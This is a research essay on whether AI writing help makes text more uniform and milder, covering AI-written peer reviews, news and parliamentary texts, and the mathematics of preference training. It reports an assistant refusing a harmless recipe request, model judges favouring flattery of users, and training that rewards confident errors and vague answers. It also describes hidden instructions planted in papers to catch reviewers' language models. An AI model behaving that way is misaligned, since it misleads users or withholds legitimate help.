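Human and AI reviews also emphasized different qualities. GPT-4o labelled the strengths and weaknesses each review mentioned. Human reviews were 32% more likely than AI reviews to mention clarity as a strength, 58% more likely to mention it as a weakness, and 32% more likely to mention the relevance of the research. AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability.

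These relative figures make some modest differences look large. About 17% of human reviews praised a paper's clarity, compared with roughly 12% of AI reviews. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviews were longer, averaging 507 words against 424 for the rest. The extra length left more room to mention reproducibility and scalability, but it can't explain why AI reviews mentioned clarity less.

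Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of different papers were also more alike, with an average embedding similarity of 0.486 compared with 0.467 for other reviews (*d* = 0.29). The gap halved to *d* = 0.14 when they compared reviews of similar length. It grew to *d* = 0.35 when they looked only at weaknesses and questions, so the resemblance extends beyond routine summaries.

Human scores predicted which papers the conference accepted better than AI scores did. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. But most papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is usually more reliable than a single score. The people making the final decisions may also have discounted reviews that looked AI-generated.

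### A randomized test of AI rules

Emi argues that the higher scores show reviewers letting AI judge papers for them, because scores should not change if a model only rewords the reviewer's opinion. An experiment at another machine-learning conference, ICML 2026, partly tests this argument. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared a ban on language models with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge papers or draft reviews.

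Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the researchers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. Average scores were almost identical, at 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6, but reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. In a second comparison, randomly assigned reviewers assessed the same 940 papers, and the difference in scores was 0.002 points.

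Allowing limited AI help therefore had little effect on average scores. This does not show that a review written entirely by AI would give the same score as a human one, because many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers who were banned from using language models admitted using one, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported using one in a way it prohibited.

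The detector classed 48% of a sample of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. If AI involvement raised a score by 0.2 points, a difference of 13 percentage points in its use would change the average score by less than 0.03, which the experiment could easily miss. The experiment rules out a large effect of the policy, but it can't determine what caused the gap at ICLR.

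### News in 34 languages

Words that AI uses more often than people do have also become more common in newspapers and on news sites. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, identified these words by giving GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020–2021 in each language and comparing its completions with the original endings.

Each word's score was log(*M*/*H*), where *M* is the share of the model's endings that contained the word and *H* is the share of human endings that did. A small adjustment avoids division by zero. The English verb "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings but only 16 of the human ones, for a score of 5.75. Verbs with similar meanings ranked among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

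Juzek then counted how often the 20 words the model most overused in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average increase of 15.1%. Words that the model and people had used equally often fell by an average of 4.5%. In ten languages with records going back to 2012, the rise after 2022 was larger than earlier changes.

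The comparison words make a general change in news language a less likely explanation, but changes in the news itself could still have contributed. For example, reporters may have used "revolutionize", which was on the English list, more often because they were writing about AI. Journalists may also have picked up some of these words from reading AI text. Even if AI wrote all the extra words, their spread would be weak evidence that articles had become more alike overall. Juzek notes that an earlier study of English news found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenization.

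### Parliaments and the missing measures of opinion

Parliamentary texts are better for studying changes in opinion, because politicians often use them to take a public position. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) studied written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from the Swedish Parliament. They had a model summarize texts from before ChatGPT, then had models write new versions from the summaries. They used these pairs to train a program to tell human from AI text.

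In more recent documents, the program detected a steady rise in undisclosed AI text in both parliaments from 2022 onwards. Texts from 2021 and most of 2022 served to check for false alarms. But the program was trained on complete AI drafts, so it may miss statements that a politician wrote and a model only polished. The Swedish training texts also came from a single Gemini model, which may not write like the chatbots that Swedish politicians used.

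The researchers counted texts that looked AI-generated, excluding transcribed speeches. They did not measure what those texts argued or how firmly, so a rise in AI use could accompany blander statements, fiercer ones or no change. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that AI could make a short political statement seem more extreme, but politicians and their staff may edit more carefully than the people in that experiment.

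The limited direct evidence on firmness and stance in published writing doesn't suggest that assistants are making it milder. *SciZoom* found fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts, and Wang and colleagues found more partisan political comments on Reddit. Counting hedges alone can be misleading, though. When Baumann and colleagues had models rewrite 60 conference papers to raise their review scores, the models increased the number of both hedges and emphatic words.

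### What observation can't settle

False positives on unaided human writing are unlikely to explain the ICLR figure. When Emi ran Pangram's detector on reviews from 2022, it classed none as fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 as heavily edited. At that rate, it would misclassify only about eight of the conference's 75,800 reviews. However, these are the company's own tests, and reviews from 2022 can't show how the detector treats human reviews polished by a modern chatbot. Kim and colleagues cite a study of five detectors and 50,156 reviews in which the detectors often labelled such reviews as AI-written.

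Estimates of AI use vary widely with the detection method. ICML also hid instructions in the papers that told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. This flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban. By comparison, 22.5% of reviewers admitted in a survey that they had used a model, and Pangram classed only about half of the sampled reviews as human-written. The hidden instructions caught only reviewers who gave the file to a model and left both phrases in the review. The survey relied on people admitting that they had broken the rules, and the detector may have flagged harmless polishing.

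Detectors can also distort comparisons of style. They find AI text by its typical features, so they are more likely to miss AI reviews without them, and the reviews they catch will look more alike than AI reviews in general. Binoculars flags predictable text, so if authors' own writing became more formulaic, the estimated share of AI text could rise while variation fell. Sourati and colleagues reply that they compared the share of AI text with variation in complexity, not with average complexity. That reduces the problem, but the estimated share and the variation could still change together for reasons unrelated to AI.

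Even a perfect detector of AI writing would not show what people would have written without AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to review a paper might have written a short, generous review anyway. If people who write in a plain, standard style are the first to adopt AI, their texts will be more alike than other people's whether or not AI changed them.

A comparison over time partly avoids this problem by including everyone's texts, but other things also changed after 2022. Computer scientists wrote more about language models, so their abstracts may have come to use more of the same words. Different people may have been posting stories on Reddit, and people who never used an assistant may have begun to imitate its style.

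A stronger study would follow the same authors for several years before and after they began using AI, and compare them with similar authors who did not. Readers would rate the stance and assertiveness of their opinion columns without knowing the dates, to show whether the columns had become milder or firmer. Because the study would follow the same people, a change in who was writing could not explain the results. Authors would still choose when to start using AI, so the study could not rule out every other cause.

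## Why preference-trained models produce similar text

Essays that people wrote with InstructGPT were more alike than those they wrote with a base model, but the two models differed in more than preference training. The claim that preference training makes text more similar is supported more by tests of models at successive stages of training and by the mathematics of preference training, which can turn a moderate preference among raters into a near-certainty in the model's output.

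### How a majority preference becomes a near-certainty

Preference training favours answers that score well but penalizes the model for moving too far from how it wrote before. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the standard objective, which in slightly different notation is

maximize E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π‖π₀).

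- *x* is the request and *y* is a possible answer.
- π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to request *x*.
- π₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the reference model, a copy from before preference training.
- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score, and E is the average over the answers the model gives.
- KL(π‖π₀), here the sum of π log(π/π₀) over all possible answers, measures how far the model has moved from the reference model.
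- β is a positive number that sets the penalty for moving away.

The best possible model under this objective is

π\*(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where exp(*z*) means *e* to the power *z*, and *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective for a single request as β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the model in training, and KL is never negative, so the total is highest when KL is zero and π equals π\*. Each answer therefore keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

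Suppose the reference model is equally likely to start a letter about Mill Road with "I am writing to express my concern" or "My kids can't get across Mill Road safely", and 80% of raters prefer the first. A reward model usually learns scores *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the two openings such that 1 / (1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁)) equals the share of raters who prefer the first. Here, *r*₁ − *r*₂ is log(0.8/0.2), or log 4. The odds of the first opening over the second are then exp(log 4 / β), or 4^(1/β).

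| β | Odds of the popular opening | Share of letters with the other opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 6% |
| 0.1 | About a million to 1 | 0.0001% |

At β = 1, the model uses each opening in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it. But Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, the model almost never uses the opening that a fifth of raters preferred.

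They argue that the same thing happens with synonyms, even when people barely care which word a writer uses. Whether it does depends on how evenly raters split. If exactly half the raters prefer each word, the odds stay at 1 to 1 for any β. A 52–48 split gives odds of only 2.2 to 1 at β = 0.1, but about 3,000 to 1 at β = 0.01.

The formula also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores matched these ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality. If people consider two answers equally good but a reward model scores one 0.5 points higher, the odds of the trained model producing that answer rather than the other become 148 to 1 at β = 0.1.

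These odds describe the ideal solution, and real training stops before reaching it. A reward model also scores whole answers, so a single phrase may hardly affect the score.

### Giving variety its own weight

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which both keeps the model's answers likely under the reference model and keeps the model from putting all its probability on a few of them. Increasing the penalty's weight, β, would preserve more variety but also undo more of what the model learned from raters.

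Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty in two:

maximize E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π₀).

H(π) is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model. When α equals β, the objective is the standard one. In the Mill Road example, the odds now depend on α instead of β, and are about 1,000 to 1 at α = 0.2 and 4 to 1 at α = 1.

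The researchers tested the method on a small model, Mistral 7B, which wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. After ordinary preference training, it often named the doctor Amelia. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, gave more variety but turned many of the words into nonsense. Soft Preference Learning with α set to twice β gave similar variety with much less nonsense.

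Quality still fell at high values of α, so the best results came from settings well short of those that would match raters' preferences exactly. One possible reason is that some disagreement between raters is error, and following the majority helps remove it. Another possible reason is that Soft Preference Learning raises the reference model's probabilities to the power β/α. If that power is only 0.1, the reference model does little to rule out nonsense.

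### Raters' taste for familiar text

The Mill Road example starts with two equally likely openings, but a base model usually assigns some phrasings much higher probabilities than others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters strengthen this tendency because they favour typical text even when it is no better. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have encountered often, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better.

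Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. They use a base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical it is, and split the reward into two parts (plus noise):

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*ₜ(*x*, *y*) + *w* log π₀(*y*|*x*).

Here *r*ₜ is the answer's true usefulness and *w* is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives

π\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*)^γ exp(*r*ₜ(*x*, *y*)/β), with γ = 1 + *w*/β,

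where ∝ means "is proportional to". If raters have any bias towards typical text, γ is above 1 and common answers become more common.

For example, suppose a base model produces three equally good openings with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If *w* equals β, then γ is 2, and squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. The most common opening becomes more likely even though nobody thinks it is more useful than the others.

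To test for the bias, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human-rated answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. People tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of *w* was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

This is good evidence that raters favour predictable answers, but some of that preference may be justified. Even among correct answers, a clearer one may be both easier to predict and more helpful.

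We also can't tell from these estimates how strong the effect on a model would be. Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Putting 0.57 into the formula with β = 0.1 gives a γ of 6.7. But if 0.57 applies to the average over a 100-token answer, the weight on the whole answer is a hundredth as large, and γ is about 1.06. Even a γ of 1.06 could matter, because the probabilities of two long answers can differ by enormous factors.

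### Which stage of training removes variety

Zhang and colleagues also measured variety at successive stages of Tulu 3's training. Tulu 3 is a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released the intermediate versions. Each version wrote several continuations of the same poems, and the diversity score was 100% minus the average similarity of the continuations' embeddings.

| Version of the model | Diversity |
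|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After training on examples of good answers | 20.8% |
| After preference training | 10.8% |

Preference training caused only part of the loss in diversity. It halved the diversity that remained, but about 70% of the total loss had already happened when the model was fine-tuned on examples. Some of that earlier loss may have been harmless, since a base model's output can be varied partly because some of it is off-task.

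In an earlier study, *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) compared five pairs of small models, each with and without preference training. In four pairs, the model without preference training had already learned to follow instructions, so the two models differed less in other ways than GPT-3 and InstructGPT did. The researchers had each model play many different people, who chose colours to go with words and judged which animals or politicians were most alike. No model's answers varied as much as real people's, and the preference-trained models' answers generally varied less than those of their partners.

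Four of the five preference-trained models were trained on AI feedback, so human raters' preference for familiar text can't fully explain the loss of variety. But an AI judge could also favor familiar text, because it learned from human writing.

Preference training doesn't always make text more similar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a study in which preference training reduced the variety of summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed more general instructions. The paper also cites research in which some families of models lost most variety while learning from examples and others during preference training.

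Their own experiments concern training on examples. They measured how often two independent answers from a model match and divided that by how often two people's answers match. If people split evenly between two phrasings, two people's answers will match half the time. A model that uses one phrasing 90% of the time will match itself 82% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and one below 1 means it is too varied.

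Before training on more human answers, three of the four small models the researchers tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions. On programming problems, where they measured how similar the solutions were, the models' ratios were between 0.74 and 1.64. The models with ratios below 1 gave more varied solutions than people did. The training brought the ratios close to 1 on the surveys and moved them towards 1 on the programming problems.

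A developer can therefore correct low variety with enough samples of the writing it wants the model to match. More preference data won't have the same effect under the standard objective, because it would only bring the model closer to that objective's ideal solution, in which the less popular opening almost never appears.

### Asking for several answers at once

Preference training seems to hide much of a model's variety without destroying it. In a method called verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several answers with a probability for each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They reason that the most typical response to a request for one joke is a stock joke, while a request for a range of jokes most typically gets a varied set.

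When the researchers repeatedly asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," one model wrote three times about a woman named Elara who vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary requests. The preference-trained version of Tulu 3 recovered 66.8% of its base model's diversity on the poems, compared with 23.8% when asked for one poem at a time. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

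| Average rating | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain in diversity came from asking for a list, while for poems and stories, also asking for probabilities made a larger difference. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling, which asks for both, did about as well as or worse than asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o found 92.8% of the answers in up to 100 attempts when asked only for a list, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities.

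None of these tests involved revising a person's own text. Someone who wants a letter improved also needs only one version, so the extra variety reaches readers only if different people pick different drafts. If most people take the first draft listed, their letters could still be very similar.

### Similarity between different companies' models

If each company's assistant had its own habits, people could keep some variety by using different assistants. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested this by giving 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests. Their main comparison used seven models, each from a different company. The models' answers were individually about as original as people's, but much more similar to one another. The table gives the average distance between answers, where a higher number means more variety.

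| Task | Seven models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Creative uses for an everyday object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| A chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The form of the answers could explain part of the gap in similarity between models and people. When the researchers counted only one-word uses for objects, the gap shrank by about half, but the models' answers were still clearly more alike than the people's.

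Choosing a model from another company made little difference. In the 2025 version of the study, the average distance was 0.441 among five models from Meta and 0.445 among the seven companies' models, a difference that chance could easily produce. However, Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, reports that models from the same company were even more alike than those from different companies.

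Telling the models to be bold and promising them $200 for the highest score raised the distance on the object task from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the figure for people. According to Dolan, raising the temperature also increased variety, but the models soon produced gibberish.

Jiang and colleagues found similar convergence on requests that real people had sent to chatbots. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in their descriptions of phone cases.

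Those averages are much higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that the researchers measured for answers to unrelated requests, but two answers to the same request would be similar even if their ideas were different, because they share a topic and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

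Some convergence remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs were above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 of the original models' metaphors about time, and 90% compared time to a river.

People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a human sample to show whether models do so more often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that most answers came from chatbots. For now, Wenger and Kenett's comparison with people is the better evidence that models are unusually alike, although listing uses for a fork is very different from writing a letter.

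Preference training alone doesn't explain why separate companies' models give the same answers. Wenger told Dolan that most models learn from roughly the same internet text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may also share data sources or train their models on text from other models, but they haven't determined the cause.

Preference training could strengthen a resemblance that began this way. If two companies' base models both choose among three openings with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, they will pick the same one 38% of the time. Typicality bias with a γ of 2 raises that to 50%. But if the models favoured different openings, the same bias could make their choices match less often. Wenger and Kenett tested only models that companies had already tuned as assistants, so their results can't show how alike the base models were.

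### The most common answer is not the middle one

Both mechanisms can make text more alike, but neither explains why it would become milder. The formula raises the probability of whatever earns a high reward. If 80% of raters preferred the bolder of two equally likely openings, the model would favor the bold one by about a million to one at β = 0.1. This fits Röttger and colleagues' finding in the UK that AI-assisted writers seemed more alike and more confident.

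Typicality bias favours the most common answer, not the average of all the answers, so it doesn't push opinions towards the middle either. Suppose 55% of a base model's letters about Mill Road support closing it, 35% oppose closing it and 10% are neutral. If all the letters are equally good and γ is 3, the preference-trained model's letters will be about 79% in support, 20% opposed and 0.5% neutral.

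The bias towards typical text could still make prose blander by removing specific details. An unusual detail, such as a particular near miss outside the bakery, is improbable, so the model will tend to replace it with something more general. This wouldn't necessarily make the prose less forceful, because a stock phrase such as "enough is enough" can be as forceful as an original one. These mechanisms would make a model's opinions neutral only if neutral answers were already the most common or raters preferred them.

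## Whether preference training makes models cautious or assertive

Preference training amplifies whatever earns a high reward, so it could make a model either assertive or cautious. Critics who find assistants bland tend to expect caution, because they think raters and companies mostly reward inoffensive text.

There is a good case that preference training makes models cautious. When a chatbot has a billion users, an insulting answer embarrasses its maker far more than a dull one. Companies therefore write rules to keep their models from taking sides in political disputes, and they have raters mark down harmful answers. Raters also disagree about politics, so an answer that takes a side will annoy some of them, while a balanced one will annoy hardly any. A reward model trained on their choices scores mild text slightly higher, and further training on those scores makes the chatbot write mildly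 by habit. It then writes everyone's letters in the same careful manner, so a resident who is furious about Mill Road gets back a letter that is polite, hedged and fair to both sides.

The argument combines claims about tone, hedging and neutrality, and any of them could be true without the others. "Please shut Mill Road to cars this week" is polite, but it contains no hedge and firmly supports closing the road to cars.

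### A more pleasant tone

The claim about tone has early support from a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with language models and compared two answers at each step. In conversations about ordinary tasks, such as editing a document, they picked the more helpful and honest answer. In other conversations, they tried to draw out harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, so that training could steer the model away from it.

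The researchers then asked models to finish sentences about racial and religious groups, such as "The Atheist man was very", and had another program score the sentiment of each completion. Preference-trained models generally wrote much more positively than models without this training, whichever group the sentence was about.

The task resembles writing assistance, since the model continues a sentence that someone else began. But people often write hateful things about these groups, so training against harmful text should have its largest effect here. The scoring was also crude. The program gave a score close to zero to a completion that described the atheist as critical of religious dogma and eager to base his ethics on reason and observation.

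A later analysis of Anthropic's comparisons suggests that toxicity did matter to the raters. In Oprea and Bâra (2026), *Preference learning in shades of gray*, a text-only model was right 72% of the time about which of two answers raters had chosen. Adding a toxicity score raised this to 78%, which improved accuracy more than adding the answer's length or a refusal marker did. Given their task, raters probably preferred the less toxic answer, though the gain alone doesn't show this.

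Newer assistants also write pleasantly. In a UK study of 2025 chatbots by Röttger and colleagues, readers found people who wrote with AI friendlier, more optimistic and less angry. The study compared AI text with people's own writing, not models at different stages of training, so it can't show that preference training caused the difference. Still, this study and the Anthropic result make the claim about tone the best-supported part of the hypothesis.

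A model can also be pleasant by agreeing with the user, which would make an opinion stronger rather than milder. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models chose between pairs of answers to questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy. One answer in each pair agreed more with the user. People chose it about half the time, but three commercial models used as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. If a company uses models like these as judges in training, its assistant may learn to endorse whatever the resident thinks about Mill Road.

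### Raters prefer text that sounds sure

The evidence on hedging mostly goes against the hypothesis. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some texts cautious and others authoritative. One group of crowdworkers rated each text's quality, a second marked its errors, and a third rated how assertive it was.

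Quality and assertiveness correlated at *r* = 0.68. The cautious texts received the lowest quality ratings, while the authoritative ones scored slightly higher than texts written without special instructions.

The researchers also checked a sample of the texts themselves and found that crowdworkers had missed many factual errors, especially in assertive texts. Raters can't penalize an error they haven't noticed, so preference training could reward a model for stating errors confidently.

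Some of the correlation probably has little to do with hedging. The cautious instruction was to respond "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", which is much more drastic than adding "perhaps". Asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Raters would mark that down. The instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and in a separate experiment by the same researchers, refusing lowered a text's overall rating more than any other kind of error. If the correlation includes refusals, it partly reflects whether the model did the task.

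Raters disliked refusals of harmless requests, which is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis that preference training makes models cautious. Summaries and recipes are rarely controversial, though, and raters might value caution more in an answer about abortion.

Hosking and colleagues also looked at whether training affects assertiveness. At a given level of quality, Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. They call this result preliminary because the models differed in both base model and training. The comparison model, Cohere's Command, had also learned from preference scores, though by a different method.

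In the study's own examples, Command gave the sloe gin recipe when asked with no special instruction, while Llama 2 gave no recipe and warned that making the drink at home might be illegal in some places. A model can therefore be assertive on average and still be cautious about anything that looks slightly dangerous. Someone who mostly sees the cautious responses will think that training has made models cautious.

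### A reward model's penalty for hedges

A single hedge is a much smaller change than a pose of ignorance. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested hedging more directly. They gave a publicly available reward model questions about capital cities, with answers that began plainly, with a booster or with a hedge. They also showed 25 people the beginnings of such answers and asked them whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

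| Kind of answer | Example | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's Nouakchott." | 4.03 | Nearly 90% |
| With a booster | "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." | 0.82 | Nearly 90% |
| With a hedge | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." | −1.86 | About 10% |

The reward model penalized hedges heavily, but it also scored boosters such as "clearly" and "without doubt" well below plain statements. Training with it would therefore push a model towards plain statements.

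Plain statements can still make a writer seem more confident. People relied on them about as often as on answers with boosters, so they apparently took a missing hedge as a sign of certainty. If an assistant deletes "perhaps" and "it seems" from a letter about Mill Road, the resident will probably sound surer, even without added boosters. This could help explain why readers in the UK study found AI-assisted writers more confident.

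The human comparisons used to train the reward model show a much weaker preference. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, and boosters appeared in 2.72% and 2.95%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

That difference is small compared with the gap between the reward model's scores. Even if 59% of raters preferred the plain text and 41% the hedged one, the usual formula for a reward model would put the two scores only 0.36 points apart, but the actual gap was 5.89 points. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a hedge matters more in a one-line answer about a capital city than in a long text. But the reward model may have turned raters' slight dislike of hedging into a severe penalty, which preference training would amplify.

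### Hedges before and after preference training

Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training by asking them multiple-choice questions, usually with a request to say how certain they were. OpenAI's base model davinci produced more hedges than boosters, as did text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on examples of good answers. Text-davinci-003, which also had preference training, produced more boosters than hedges. The same reversal occurred between the base and chat versions of Llama 2.

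The comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 is the most informative because both models belong to the same series and had already learned to follow instructions. It separates the effect of preference training from that of earlier stages better than Padmakumar and He's essay experiment, which compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT. With Llama 2, training on examples and preference training both changed, so either could have caused the reversal.

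Six of the nine assistants that Zhou and colleagues tested used significantly more boosters than hedges, but Claude 2 was more balanced, and two of the smaller models used more hedges. When the researchers asked a question without mentioning certainty, only 5% of answers contained a booster or a hedge. Answers with boosters were wrong 47% of the time.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and they were answering questions rather than editing people's writing. A model that states its own answers plainly might still add hedges when it edits someone else's argument.

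### Why newer models might hedge more

Recent GPT versions add hedges when researchers ask them to make a paper withstand peer review. The dislike of hedges that raters showed in the past can't explain this, so companies may now reward something different in training.

One possibility is a rule about uncertainty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Suppose a developer gave these outcomes 10, 8, 0, −4 and −10 points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected scores are

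- 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 for a confident answer, and
- 8*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 4 for a hedged one.

The hedged answer scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.75. Below one third, giving no answer scores higher still. The numbers are invented, but any scoring that ranks the outcomes in this order will favour hedging at some levels of doubt if a hedge reduces the penalty for an error enough.

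This is sensible when the model answers a question itself, but it works badly if the model treats someone else's claim the same way. A model that sees one paragraph of a paper may be only 60% sure of a result that the author has checked many times. By the scoring above, the model should hedge the result, although the author has good reason not to.

The rule can't be the whole explanation, because it is older than the behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* already listed "Express uncertainty" among the defaults in 2024, but GPT-4o, released that year, added hardly any unsupported doubts to research papers. OpenAI may have trained later models to follow the rule more closely.

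AI judges may also have caused the change. The AI reviewers in the study by Liao and colleagues tended to reward such doubts in single paragraphs, so a model trained with the help of similar judges could learn to write this way even though human raters prefer plainer text. There is no direct evidence yet that either the rule or AI judges were the cause.

### Vague text without hedges

Writing can also be bland without hedging. The sentence "Closing Mill Road would support safety, wellbeing, local business and community life" contains four unqualified claims but gives an opponent very little to argue with.

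Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models favour vague writing. They collected 100 questions about research on language technology and had GPT-4o write two answers to each, of roughly the same length. One answer explained a point in detail, while the other mentioned many aspects without explaining any. On average, four reward models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time. Their rankings differed from human judgments on more than half of the pairs, although the only human judges were three of the researchers.

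Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. This resembles the idea that models learn to avoid offence, except that they would be learning to avoid noticeable errors. The explanation fits Hosking and colleagues' results better than a general preference for caution does, because a broad claim in a firm voice sounds assertive but gives raters few facts to check.

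The researchers greatly reduced the problem by training the reward models on 1,000 more comparisons in which the vague answer lost. The models then chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often, and their scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. So preference training doesn't have to favour vagueness if developers check for this bias and correct it.

It is less clear that reward models' preference for vague answers affects people's letters. The questions were technical and had no political content, and the researchers did not train an assistant with the biased reward models to see what it would write. Readers in the UK study also found AI-assisted paragraphs far more informative than people's own, which seems to be evidence that the paragraphs weren't vague, unless readers were impressed by the number of points a paragraph mentioned. GPT-4o was told to make the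 vague answers sound comprehensive, so some readers might well call such answers informative.

### Rules for the model's own opinions

The rules that companies write may affect a model's neutrality more than raters' preferences do. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a model asked whether the wealthy should pay more tax should by default give the main arguments on each side and take no position. The example answer concludes that the decision involves "balancing revenue goals, economic impact, and societal values". A chatbot in the essay trial by Abdulhai and colleagues ended an essay in a similarly noncommittal way.

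The rule has limits. Models should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong, and they should answer factual questions according to the evidence. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where no reasonable opposing view exists. If someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should say yes, and discussing differing perspectives would break the rule.

Such rules can enter preference training directly. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution, a document on the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, to create training data and rank answers. A model could therefore learn to prefer a kind of answer because its developer chose it, regardless of what ordinary raters think. Raters' preferences may therefore not explain all the effects of preference training.

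Written rules are weak evidence of how models behave. Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the document, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

### Rules for text written on a user's behalf

A resident's letter expresses the resident's opinion, so there is no reason for the model to balance it. OpenAI's rules recognize this:

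| Request | What the *Model Spec* asks for |
|---|---|
| Should the wealthy pay more tax? | Both sides, with no position |
| Write an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys | A one-sided argument |
| Taxes are bad, so change my mind | The case for taxes |
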